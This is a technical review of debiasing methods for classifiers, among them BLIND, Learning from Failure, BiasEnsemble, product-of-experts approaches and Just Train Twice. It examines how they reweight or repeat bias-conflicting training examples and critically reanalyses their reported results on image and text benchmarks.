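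Much of the comparison with BLIND in *MABR* probably reuses Orgad and Belinkov's results rather than replicating them. For biographies with BERT, Yin and colleagues report sufficiency scores of 1.559 for ordinary training and 1.097 for BLIND, the same figures as in Orgad and Belinkov's table. Fresh runs would be unlikely to match to three decimals, particularly when BLIND's score varies so much between seeds. Yin and colleagues' figures for tweets differ from the original ones, with BLIND lowering BERT's TPR gap from 0.243 to 0.202 and its accuracy from 0.771 to 0.759. They give no standard deviations.

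### What the detector can predict

BLIND's detector is a linear layer that never receives the task label. With BERT, it correctly predicted the main model's success or failure for 85% of biographies and 76% of tweets. A detector that always predicted success would have scored almost the same, because the main model was right on 82.6% of biographies and 76.1% of tweets.

The comparison depends on which examples the figures come from. The main model's accuracies are for the balanced test set. The main model is usually right more often on training examples, so always predicting success would score higher there, possibly higher than a detector with 85% accuracy.

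Yin and colleagues found similar results with BERT on tweets, where every detector had an accuracy above 0.79 before adversarial training and above 0.76 afterwards. They take this as evidence that the detectors can tell when the main model succeeds, but a detector that always predicts success would also have scored close to this, since the main model's test accuracy was 0.771 with ordinary training and 0.766 with *MABR*.

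The probabilities from BLIND's detector were off by about 3 percentage points on average. This good calibration doesn't show that the detector can tell which examples the model will get right, because a detector that gave every example the overall success rate would have no calibration error.

Orgad and Belinkov's separate figures for successes and failures are more useful. With BERT, the detector penalized 94–95% of the main model's successes and 22–33% of its failures, depending on the task. "Penalized" presumably means the detector predicted the outcome correctly, so the example lost weight. With DeBERTa, the shares were 95% of successes and 13% of failures for tweets, and 94% and 36% for biographies.

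If we apply the DeBERTa shares to 1,000 test tweets, the main model gets 782 right and 218 wrong. The detector would correctly predict 743 of the successes and 28 of the failures, or 771 in total, 11 fewer than if it always predicted success. On 1,000 biographies, it would be right on 844, 9 more than if it always predicted success.

So the detector's accuracy is little evidence that it works, but its predictions do carry some information about which examples the model gets wrong. Among the biographies for which it predicts failure in this calculation, 54% are actual failures, compared with 16.5% of all biographies. For tweets, the figures are 42% and 22%. The signal is weak, especially for tweets, where BLIND's advantage over the control is also hardest to see.

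The success detector doesn't seem to pick up how clearly a text reveals the person's group. Orgad and Belinkov trained a demographics detector on the same vectors and counted how often both detectors penalized the same example. The last column below, calculated from their DeBERTa figures, gives the overlap we would expect if the two detectors were independent.

| Examples | Success detector | Demographics detector | Both | Both, if unrelated |
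|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, successes | 95% | 86% | 82% | 82% |
| Tweets, failures | 13% | 82% | 11% | 11% |
| Biographies, successes | 94% | 90% | 84% | 85% |
| Biographies, failures | 36% | 93% | 34% | 33% |

The overlap is within a percentage point of what chance would produce. The success detector could still be responding to the shortcut, because a female nurse's biography and a female surgeon's can reveal gender equally well, but only the surgeon's is bias-conflicting. A more direct test would count how many of the examples that keep most of their weight are bias-conflicting, such as biographies of female surgeons and male nurses.

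After training BERT with BLIND, Orgad and Belinkov trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a person's gender or race from BERT's vectors. They measured how easily the probe learned by training it on increasing portions of the data, from 2% to 100%. As γ rose, gender and race became harder to predict, although the trend was noisy. BLIND thus removed some demographic information without using demographic labels. But task accuracy also fell as γ rose, so the vectors may have lost information in general. Probing for something unrelated to demographics or the task, such as text length, would help show whether the loss was specific to demographic information.

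### What a detector does when it has learned nothing about individuals

In the example of the thousand biographies, a detector that used only the overall success rate still gave the 900 correct answers and the 100 errors equal total weight, because at γ = 1 each correct answer had a weight of 0.1 and each error a weight of 0.9.

The same thing happens at any success rate. If the main model is right on a share r of n examples and the detector always outputs r, the total weights are

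$$W_{\text{right}} = n\,r\,(1-r)^{\gamma}, \qquad W_{\text{wrong}} = n\,(1-r)\,r^{\gamma}$$

With γ = 1, the errors and the correct examples each have a total weight of n r(1 − r), so the errors always get half of the weight. With γ = 2, their share is r, the current success rate. If a model is right on 86% of its examples, for instance, the 14% it gets wrong get 86% of the weight. This requires only the success rate and no second classifier.

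The random-label control can't test for this effect, but it works better for the demographics detector. If the two groups are the same size, a demographics detector that has learned nothing gives every example a probability of 0.5. All the weights are then equal, so any change in bias must come from what the detector has learned about individual texts.

Plain focal loss would be another useful comparison, but Orgad and Belinkov don't include it among their baselines. It also needs no second classifier, since it computes its weights from p, the probability that the main model gives to the correct class. In the thousand biographies, p is 0.9 for the correct answers and 0.1 for the errors, so with γ = 1 the weights (1 − p)^γ are again 0.1 and 0.9. Focal loss, the constant detector and BLIND would all treat this dataset identically. On real data they would differ, because a model is more confident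 about some answers than others. Orgad and Belinkov mention that Rajič and colleagues (2022) tried plain focal loss on natural language inference. It improved accuracy on data unlike the training data, but by less than debiased focal loss did. The debiased version used a second classifier built around a known shortcut, so the result doesn't show whether a success detector has the same advantage.

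The later versions of BLIND that use predicted success, from Pérez-Peralta and colleagues and from Lin and colleagues' work on emotion in speech, could help to answer this. In these versions, a constant detector gives every example the same weight, whether the main model is right or wrong, so any benefit must come from differences between the detector's predictions. Running both rules on the same data, along with a constant detector, would show how much each part contributes.

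The closest existing evidence comes from *MABR*, which uses its detectors to choose examples for adversarial training instead of reweighting. Yin and colleagues compared a version that flags examples using only the detectors with one that flags only the main model's errors. With BERT, the detectors gave a smaller TPR gap on both tweets (0.139 versus 0.173) and biographies (0.119 versus 0.129), and they also did better on both tasks with the second encoder. This suggests that a detector can find something that the errors alone don't reveal. However, these detectors were on every encoder layer and flagged about 70% of the examples after the first epoch, far more than the main model gets wrong. The advantage could therefore come from how many examples were flagged as well as which ones.

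## Training a deliberately biased model alongside the main one: Learning from Failure

BLIND weights examples using the main model's own successes and failures, which reveal less about the shortcut as the model learns the task. Learning from Failure (Nam et al.) instead uses the errors of a separate, deliberately biased model, which trains on the same data with a loss that pushes it towards the shortcut. The main model trains at the same time and gives more weight to examples on which the biased model has a high loss. This works only if the biased model learns the shortcut and little else, and much of the later research is about how to keep it from also learning the task.

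### Harmful and harmless correlations

The experiments with coloured digits showed that a correlation misleads a network only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the task. Nam and colleagues found the same in Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, distorted in ten ways such as fog or pixelation. In training, 99% of the photographs of each object had the same distortion. A network trained to name the object scored 22.7% on test images without this link, compared with 80.0% for a network trained without the link. When the task was to name the distortion, the skewed training data lowered accuracy only from 99.6% to 98.3%. Nam and colleagues call the correlation malignant in the first case and benign in the second.

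*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) describes the same asymmetry in X-rays whose source was correlated with the patient's health. A model trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned to recognize the source, while a model trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of using the patient's health.

The early gap in loss between bias-conflicting and bias-aligned examples appears only with malignant correlations, so a first model's losses can identify bias-conflicting examples when the shortcut does harm. Someone still has to judge whether the unwanted feature is easier to learn, and Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this yes-or-no judgement.

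### A loss that strengthens the shortcut

The first model trains with generalized cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p) = \frac{1-p^{q}}{q}$$

As before, p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The setting q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula approaches ordinary cross-entropy, −log p, and at q = 1 it is simply 1 − p. Its gradient is the gradient of cross-entropy (CE) multiplied by p^q:

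$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta} = p^{q}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}$$

Nam and colleagues used q = 0.7, so the factor is about 0.93 when p is 0.9, 0.62 when p is 0.5, and 0.20 when p is 0.1. Focal loss does the opposite and shrinks the gradient most for examples the model already gets right.

With cross-entropy, each of the thousand biographies pulls on the score of its correct class with a force of 1 − p. If a model uses only the pronoun and gives the occupation that goes with it a probability of 0.9, the 900 bias-aligned biographies pull with a total force of 900 × 0.1 = 90, and the 100 bias-conflicting ones pull the other way with 100 × 0.9 = 90. The forces balance, so the model settles at 0.9. With generalized cross-entropy, the totals at that point are about 84 and 18, so the model becomes more confident and settles at about 0.9993. Its cross-entropy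 on a female surgeon is then about 7.3 instead of 2.3, which makes her much easier to distinguish from a female nurse.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) designed the loss for data with wrong labels, in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. A mislabeled example usually gets a low p, so the factor p^q reduces its influence. Nam and colleagues use the same property to keep the first model from learning bias-conflicting examples. The length of training also becomes less critical, because the first model is less likely to memorize those examples. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (2024) uses the loss for the same reason.

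### The weight and a worked example

The two networks train together from the start. For each batch, the training program updates the first model with generalized cross-entropy, then updates the main model with ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by a weight for each example:

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_B}{\mathrm{CE}_B + \mathrm{CE}_D}$$

CE_B is the first model's cross-entropy on the example, and CE_D is the main model's. B and D stand for "biased" and "debiased". The weight is 0.5 when the two losses are equal, and it approaches 1 as the first model's loss grows relative to the main model's. To keep the weights stable, Nam and colleagues calculate them from moving averages of the losses.

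Suppose that the first model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.99 for every woman, and that the main model gives the correct occupation 0.7 for both a female nurse and a female surgeon:

| Biography | First model's p | CE_B | Main model's p | CE_D | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.027 |
| Female surgeon | 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.928 |

The surgeon counts about 34 times as much as the nurse. With 450 female nurses and 50 female surgeons, the surgeons get 79% of the women's total weight, so the pronoun becomes a shortcut in the opposite direction, as it did in BLIND with γ = 2.

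The formula also limits how much each example can contribute to the main model's total loss. The weighted loss is CE_B × CE_D / (CE_B + CE_D), which is always smaller than CE_B. If the first model's loss on an example is 0.01, that example adds less than 0.01, however badly the main model does on it. This is harmless if the first model got the example right by using the shortcut and enough other examples teach the task. But if the first model has learned the task itself, the main model loses useful training examples.

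### Results on images

The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs, on test images in which the shortcut is unrelated to the label. Group DRO is a training method that uses group labels to minimize the loss of the worst-off group.

| Dataset | Bias-aligned share of training data | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 77.6 | 85.4 | 84.5 |
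| Colored MNIST | 98% | 62.3 | 80.5 | 76.3 |
| Colored MNIST | 99% | 50.3 | 74.0 | 71.3 |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 35.3 | 63.4 | 59.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.2 | 60.0 | 53.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 98% | 30.2 | 49.4 | 40.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99% | 22.7 | 41.4 | 32.1 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 17.9 | 31.7 | 29.3 |

Surprisingly, a method without group labels beats one that has them. This may be because these datasets have 100 groups, most of them tiny. When 99.5% of its images are bias-aligned, Colored MNIST has about 300 bias-conflicting images spread over 90 groups. With only three or four images per group, the loss of the worst group is a poor guide for training.

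The advantage over Group DRO mostly disappears on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs where gender is the shortcut. When predicting hair colour, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images from 52.5% to 81.2%, compared with 83.4% for Group DRO. Accuracy on bias-aligned images, calculated from the published averages, barely changed, from 88% to 87%. When predicting heavy makeup, the gain on bias-conflicting images was smaller, from 33.8% to 45.5%, and Group DRO reached 50.2%.

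Nam and colleagues also built a dataset of six actions, each with a typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall. The 1,941 training images show the actions in their typical places, and the 654 test images show them elsewhere. Learning from Failure raised average accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. This result doesn't fit the method's explanation well, because the training set was meant to contain no bias-conflicting examples for the first model to find. It may have contained some anyway, or giving more weight to difficult images may have helped for another reason. By contrast, *BiasEdit* (2026) reports that earlier methods trained on fully biased data often did worse than random guessing on bias-conflicting test images. It proposes editing the training images to create the missing combinations.

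Another test suggests the weights can overcorrect. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran Learning from Failure on their own version of Colored MNIST. Accuracy was 65.6% on bias-conflicting images and only 57.2% on bias-aligned ones, though the bias-aligned accuracy varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points.

### Keeping the first model biased

The gain depends almost entirely on the first model's loss function. When Nam and colleagues replaced generalized cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy on Colored MNIST at 99% fell from 74.01% to 49.90%, about the same as ordinary training's 50.34%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it fell from 41.4% to 25.2%. Their explanation is that an ordinarily trained network partly learns the task, reaching about 50% on bias-conflicting images, while their first model stays close to random guessing. The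 weight formula also suggests that two similar networks with the same loss function will have similar losses on each example, so all the weights stay near 0.5 and the main model trains almost as if there were no weights.

Generalized cross-entropy doesn't completely solve the problem. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared the usual first model with one trained directly on labels for the shortcut. The usual model did better on unbiased test images, which is a bad sign here because it means the model had learned some of the task from the few bias-conflicting examples.

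Their solution, BiasEnsemble, removes those examples from the first model's training data. They briefly train several models, for example five, from different random starting points. If at least three give an example's correct class a probability below some threshold, the first model doesn't train on that example. It still evaluates the example, so the main model can give it a high weight. Using several models helps because each may pick up a different part of the shortcut. In pictures of faces, one model relied mainly on the lips to predict gender and another on the hairstyle.

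Lee and colleagues report consistent gains from BiasEnsemble, but Kuang and colleagues report mixed results. On strongly biased data, adding BiasEnsemble to Learning from Failure raised accuracy from 64.6% to 67.6% on Colored MNIST but lowered it from 39.0% to 36.6% on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

Recent methods still use briefly trained first models. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), for example, trains one for a single epoch and uses its predictions in place of missing group labels. However, many image classifiers now use features from a large pretrained model that stays fixed, and Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* that error-based methods assume the encoder can still be trained. They instead look for pairs of images from different classes that the fixed encoder places unusually close together. On UrbanCars, where the shortcuts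 are the background and an accompanying object, 94.8% of the selected pairs shared at least one shortcut, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes.

### Shallow and weak first models for text

Researchers working on language built the same kind of first model by limiting what it can learn rather than by changing the loss. They either gave it very little data or made it very small. In both cases, the first model finishes training before the main model starts and then stays fixed.

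Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, trained their biased model on little data. To see when BERT learns a shortcut, they added numbers to some of the hypotheses in MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. The number usually indicated the correct label. Early in training, BERT got almost everything right when the number was correct and almost everything wrong when it was misleading. For the real data, they therefore trained a copy of BERT on only 2,000 of the 392,000 MNLI examples, for three epochs. Repeating the examples makes the model more confident. After one epoch on 5,000 examples, most of its predictions had a probability of only about 0.4, too close to an even split between the three classes to separate the examples well.

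They tried three ways to use the first model's output. The simplest gives each example a weight of 1 − b, where b is the probability that the first model assigns to the correct label. This is debiased focal loss with γ = 1, except that nobody has to specify the shortcut for the first model. The second, a product of experts, multiplies the main model's probabilities by the first model's during training and applies the loss to the combined prediction. The third, confidence regularization, makes the main model's target probabilities less certain on examples that the first model answers confidently and correctly.

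Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used a small model instead, a version of BERT with about 4 million parameters, and trained it on the full dataset. They combined it with BERT in a product of experts. With two classes, let m and w be the scores that the main and first models give to the correct answer, with 0 meaning undecided. The pull on the main model's score is then

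$$1 - \sigma(w+m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When the main model is undecided (m = 0), the pull is 0.5 if the first model is also undecided, 0.007 if it is confidently right (w = 5), and 0.993 if it is confidently wrong (w = −5). In the last case, the pull is still 0.5 when the main model reaches m = 5, where ordinary cross-entropy would exert almost no pull. The main model has to become confident enough to outweigh the first model's mistake.

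To check what the small model had learned, Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 training examples on which it was confidently wrong. In 43%, it predicted "contradiction" for a hypothesis containing a negative word, and in another 43%, it predicted "entailment" for two sentences with many words in common. Earlier researchers had found both shortcuts by hand.

The main test is HANS, a set of sentence pairs with high word overlap. The first sentence implies the second in only half of the pairs, so a model that relies on overlap alone scores 50%. PAWS is a similar test for models trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The table also includes two methods that attach the first model to a lower layer of the main one. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) trains both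 models together and uses each model's confidence to set the other's example weights. *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds the lower layer's vector to the top layer's during training, so that the top layer is less likely to encode the same shortcut, and leaves it out afterwards. This method doesn't use example weights.

| Method (accuracy, %) | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
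|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.5 | 62.4 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Utama and colleagues, reweighting | 82.3 | 69.7 | 85.2 | 57.4 |
| Utama and colleagues, confidence regularization | 84.3 | 67.1 | 89.0 | 43.0 |
| Sanh and colleagues, product of experts | 81.4 | 68.8 | – | – |
| Ghaddar and colleagues | 83.2 | 71.2 | 90.2 | 46.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 82.8 | 72.6 | 88.4 | 59.8 |

All the methods improve results on the test against the shortcut but lose some accuracy on ordinary data. The comparison favours some of them, because Ghaddar and colleagues chose their settings using the challenge tests, while Utama and colleagues used only the training data. How the first model's output is used seems to matter less on HANS than it did for images. With the same first model, and before adjustments to recover ordinary accuracy, Utama and colleagues got 68.6% with reweighting and 68.5% with a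 product of experts. By contrast, when Nam and colleagues replaced their weights with a rule that modifies the main model's predictions, accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 74.0% to 52.4%.

Accuracy also fell in some cases, which the averages don't show. In Sanh and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on the half of HANS where overlap is misleading, but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the other half. Their method did not improve accuracy on a set of MNLI examples that are hard to answer from the hypothesis alone (77.0% before and 76.5% after). On FEVER, the fact-checking task, it raised accuracy on the balanced test from 55.1% to 60.0% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 85.6% to 82.0%. Adding some standard cross-entropy to the loss recovered most of the ordinary accuracy but lost part of the gain.

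A first model that is too capable can make the main one perform badly. When Sanh and colleagues used a first model with 41.4 million parameters, the main model learned to do the opposite of the shortcut. It scored 97% on the half of HANS where word overlap misleads, but 3% on the other half and 28% on MNLI. First models trained on very little data also learn more than the shortcut. Utama and colleagues trained ten such models and tested them on examples that a simple rule based on word overlap gets wrong. One failed to train. The other nine got 56–59% of these examples right, whereas a model that followed the rule exactly would have scored zero.

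Ghaddar and colleagues limit this by giving examples less weight in the first model's training when the main model is still unsure of them. Without this step, the first model's training accuracy on FEVER rose from 70.8% to 85.7%, and the main model did worse on both ordinary and challenge data.

### When most examples contain no shortcut

Kuang and colleagues argue that benchmarks make it too easy to train a biased first model, because every training example contains a feature that strongly predicts the label. They separate two properties of a bias. Its magnitude measures how far a feature changes the distribution of labels:

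$$\rho_a = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y \mid a)\big) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid a)}$$

Here, a is one value of the shortcut feature, such as "she". The prevalence of the bias is the share of examples whose feature value has a magnitude above some threshold. In the thousand biographies, both pronouns have a magnitude of 0.51, so the prevalence is 1 for any threshold below 0.51. If half of the biographies were in the first person and contained no clue to gender, the prevalence would be 0.5. Kuang and colleagues call examples without such a clue bias-neutral.

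With a threshold of 0.1, they found a prevalence of 1 in the benchmarks but only 0.08 in COCO, a large set of photographs where skateboards tend to appear with men, and 0.15 in COMPAS, which contains risk scores for people convicted of crimes. They also show that high prevalence is unusual because a two-valued feature and a two-class label can predict each other almost perfectly only if they are about equally common. Skateboards are much rarer than men, so the presence of a man can't reliably predict a skateboard. But Kuang and colleagues note that gender and heavy makeup in CelebA, a real dataset, are distributed much as in the benchmarks.

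If most examples are bias-neutral, the first model has to learn the task to do well on them. Its loss on these examples then falls, which lowers their weight in the main model's training, even though they best teach the task without the shortcut. Kuang and colleagues tested this by changing the link between colour and digit in Colored MNIST. Their remedy, in the last column, is to destroy the task-relevant feature before the first model sees the data. For images, they cut each picture into patches and shuffle them, which removes the digit's shape but keeps its colour. The main model still trains on the original pictures.

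| Link in the training images | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | With shuffled patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of ten colours goes with one digit 98% of the time | 53.38 | 64.59 | 68.00 |
| Each of ten colours goes with one digit 50% of the time | 91.73 | 69.74 | 91.15 |
| Only one colour is linked to a digit, 98% of the time | 89.82 | 63.35 | 89.12 |
| No link | 94.14 | 70.19 | 93.18 |

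The figures are average accuracy on balanced test images. Learning from Failure improves accuracy in the first case, the usual benchmark, but lowers it by at least 22 points in the other three. The last row is the most worrying, because someone who doesn't know whether a dataset is biased could apply the method to an unbiased one and lose 24 points. BiasEnsemble reduces this loss to 10 points.

The second row is weaker evidence about prevalence than Kuang and colleagues suggest. They describe this dataset as having low prevalence, but by their own formula each colour has a magnitude of about 0.37, well above the threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence is 1. The weak link must be harming Learning from Failure there. In the third row, which is the clearer test, Learning from Failure's accuracy on bias-neutral images fell from 90.3% to 63.7%, and measurements during training confirmed that those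 images had low weights.

Shuffling the patches removes most of the harm, but average accuracy in the last three rows is still slightly below ordinary training. In the third row, accuracy on bias-conflicting images was 90.5%, compared with 85.3% for ordinary training. Shuffling works less well on Corrupted CIFAR-10, probably because colour and texture still help to identify an object after its shape is gone. With no link in the training data, ordinary training scored 67.9%, Learning from Failure 52.0%, and the version with shuffling 57.3%. In a test with one linked distortion, 8-pixel patches raised accuracy from 54.2% to 63.1%, while three other patch sizes left it between 53.7% and 55.4%.

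The remedy requires a way to destroy the task feature while leaving the shortcut intact, but it doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is. For hair colour in CelebA, Kuang and colleagues converted the photographs to greyscale. For text, they shuffled the words, which makes sense when the task depends on word order and the shortcut is a single word such as "not". Shuffling would help much less with the biographies, because a shuffled text about a surgeon still contains both "she" and "surgery".

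## Training twice and repeating the errors: Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains an ordinary model for a short time, copies the training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a new model on the enlarged dataset. Learning from Failure, by contrast, trains two networks side by side and needs a special loss function to keep the first one biased. On four benchmarks, Just Train Twice achieved about three quarters of the gain in worst-group accuracy that Group DRO achieves with group labels. But the copies have a lasting effect only if something keeps the new model from fitting every training example perfectly.

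### The procedure

1. Train the first model by ordinary training for T epochs.
2. Run it on the training set and collect the error set E, the examples it misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in E λ times and every other example once.
4. Train the main model on the new set, again by ordinary training.

The last step minimizes

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad w_i = \lambda \text{ if example } i \text{ is in } E, \text{ and } 1 \text{ otherwise}$$

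Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i, and λ = 1 gives ordinary training. In the thousand biographies, a first model that uses only the pronoun misclassifies the 100 bias-conflicting examples, so these make up E. Setting λ = 9 gives them the same total weight as the other 900. At λ = 50, surgeons would make up 85% of the weighted biographies with "she", and the pronoun would predict the opposite occupation.

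The right λ also depends on T. Suppose the first model trains for longer and memorizes 30 of the 50 female surgeons. Then only 20 remain in the error set, and λ must be 21 to reach the same balance (30 + 20 × 21 = 450). Liu and colleagues chose the T and λ that gave the main model the highest worst-group accuracy on validation examples with group labels. These were T = 60 and λ = 100 for Waterbirds, T = 1 and λ = 50 for the celebrity faces in CelebA, and T = 2 and λ = 6 for two text datasets. On Waterbirds, the method worked well with T between 40 and 60 and worse outside that range.

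Stopping early makes sense only if the model learns the shortcut before the task. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) notes that this assumption lacked a theoretical justification. It analyzes a two-layer network on a task that requires combining features, where the shortcut is linear. It proves that the shortcut dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

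*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a newer two-stage method that depends less on a single stopping point because it adds up each example's losses over many epochs. To keep the first model biased, it also weights each example by exp(−loss / median loss), recalculated after every epoch. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with five times the median loss gets 0.007.

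### Results on four datasets

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA hair colour, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the inference dataset also called MNLI, the shortcut is negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group, such as Muslims or women. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent. CVaR DRO, explained below, is an older method that concentrates on the examples with the highest loss.

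| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO (uses group labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 96.0 / 75.9 | 91.2 / 78.0 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 82.5 / 64.4 | 85.1 / 77.2 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 82.0 / 68.0 | 80.8 / 70.2 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 / 57.4 | 92.5 / 60.5 | 92.5 / 58.8 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

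On all four datasets, Just Train Twice has the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods without group labels. Its average accuracy is 4.2 points below that of ordinary training, and the largest drop is on CelebA (7.6 points).

To compare it with Group DRO, Liu and colleagues divided its gain over ordinary training by Group DRO's gain:

| Dataset | Gain, Just Train Twice | Gain, Group DRO | Share of the gap closed |
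|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 14.1 | 18.8 | 75% |
| CelebA | 33.9 | 41.7 | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 4.7 | 9.8 | 48% |
| CivilComments | 11.9 | 12.5 | 95% |

The mean of the four shares is 75%. The same calculation gives 34% for Learning from Failure and 21% for CVaR DRO.

The 95% on CivilComments is less impressive than it looks. The dataset has 16 overlapping groups, and Group DRO can't handle overlap, so Liu and colleagues ran it with four groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any demographic group. They also left out the adjustment for small groups that they used with Group DRO on the other three datasets. A better version of Group DRO might have left a larger gap to close.

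### What the error set contains

For each dataset, Liu and colleagues checked how well the error set captured the group on which ordinary training did worst. They measured recall, the share of that group in the error set, and precision, the share of the error set that belonged to that group.

| Dataset | Worst group | Recall | Precision | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% |
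| CelebA | blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | neutral pairs with a negation word | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| CivilComments | toxic comments that mention Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

The first model's errors include most of the worst group, but at least four fifths of the errors are examples from outside it. On MultiNLI, the figures imply that the error set is about 30% of the training data and that the worst group is only about twice as common there as in the full training set. This fits with Just Train Twice closing the smallest share of the gap on MultiNLI.

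We can reconstruct the whole error set for Waterbirds using each group's over-representation in that set and the group sizes in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023). The last column counts every copy at λ = 100.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Images in the new training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 4 | about 3,900 |
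| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 69 | about 7,000 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 136 | about 14,500 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | about 49 | about 4,900 |

About half of the error set is waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned, but the new training set is still far less skewed than the old one. Originally, waterbirds made up 85% of the images with a water background and under 2% of those with a land background. Adding the copies changes these shares to 67% and 56%, so the background is a much weaker predictor of the type of bird.

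Liu and colleagues think the error set contains so many waterbirds on water because waterbirds are the rarer class. When they removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, which suggests that part of the method's benefit comes from correcting the class imbalance. But they left λ unchanged, and at λ = 100 removing the images also reverses the shortcut. Landbirds would then make up 87% of the images with water, while waterbirds would still be a slight majority on land. Some of the six-point drop may come from this reversal.

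A second experiment supports the class-imbalance explanation. Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to repeat all the bias-conflicting images and no others. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below the results with the impure error set. In Waterbirds, 23% of the bias-conflicting images are waterbirds, the same share as in the full training set, so repeating them can't change the class balance at any λ.

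The mix of groups in the error set matters much more than the individual images. When Liu and colleagues swapped each image in the set for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86.0%. When they instead replaced the bias-aligned images with random picks from all bias-aligned images, about three quarters of which would be landbirds on land, accuracy fell significantly.

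On CivilComments, the class imbalance may explain nearly all of the method's effect. Toxic comments that mention any of the eight demographic groups are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and non-toxic comments that mention them are at least ten times rarer. The recall and precision figures imply that the error set is about 11% of the training data, which is also the share of toxic comments. The first model had probably learned to call almost everything non-toxic, so its error set was nearly the same as the set of toxic comments. Repeating these comments six times raises their share from 11% to about 43%. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two classes does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset.

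Losses also carry information about shortcuts beyond these four cases. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of scoring the difficulty of training examples. A score based on the error in the model's predicted probabilities identified bias-conflicting examples much better than chance on all five datasets in one comparison. But training on a less biased small subset selected by such scores didn't reliably produce a model with good worst-group accuracy.

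### CVaR DRO and the trouble with recomputing the errors

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a term from finance for the average loss in the worst cases. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest loss:

$$J_{\mathrm{CVaR}}(\theta,\alpha) = \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta) \quad\text{with}\quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n},\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1$$

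The weights q make the loss as high as the limit allows, so the αn examples with the highest loss get 1/(αn) each and the rest get zero. This guarantees that no group's average loss exceeds the weighted loss, however the groups are defined, as long as each makes up at least a fraction α of the data. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) made the method practical for large datasets, and Liu and colleagues adapted its training code.

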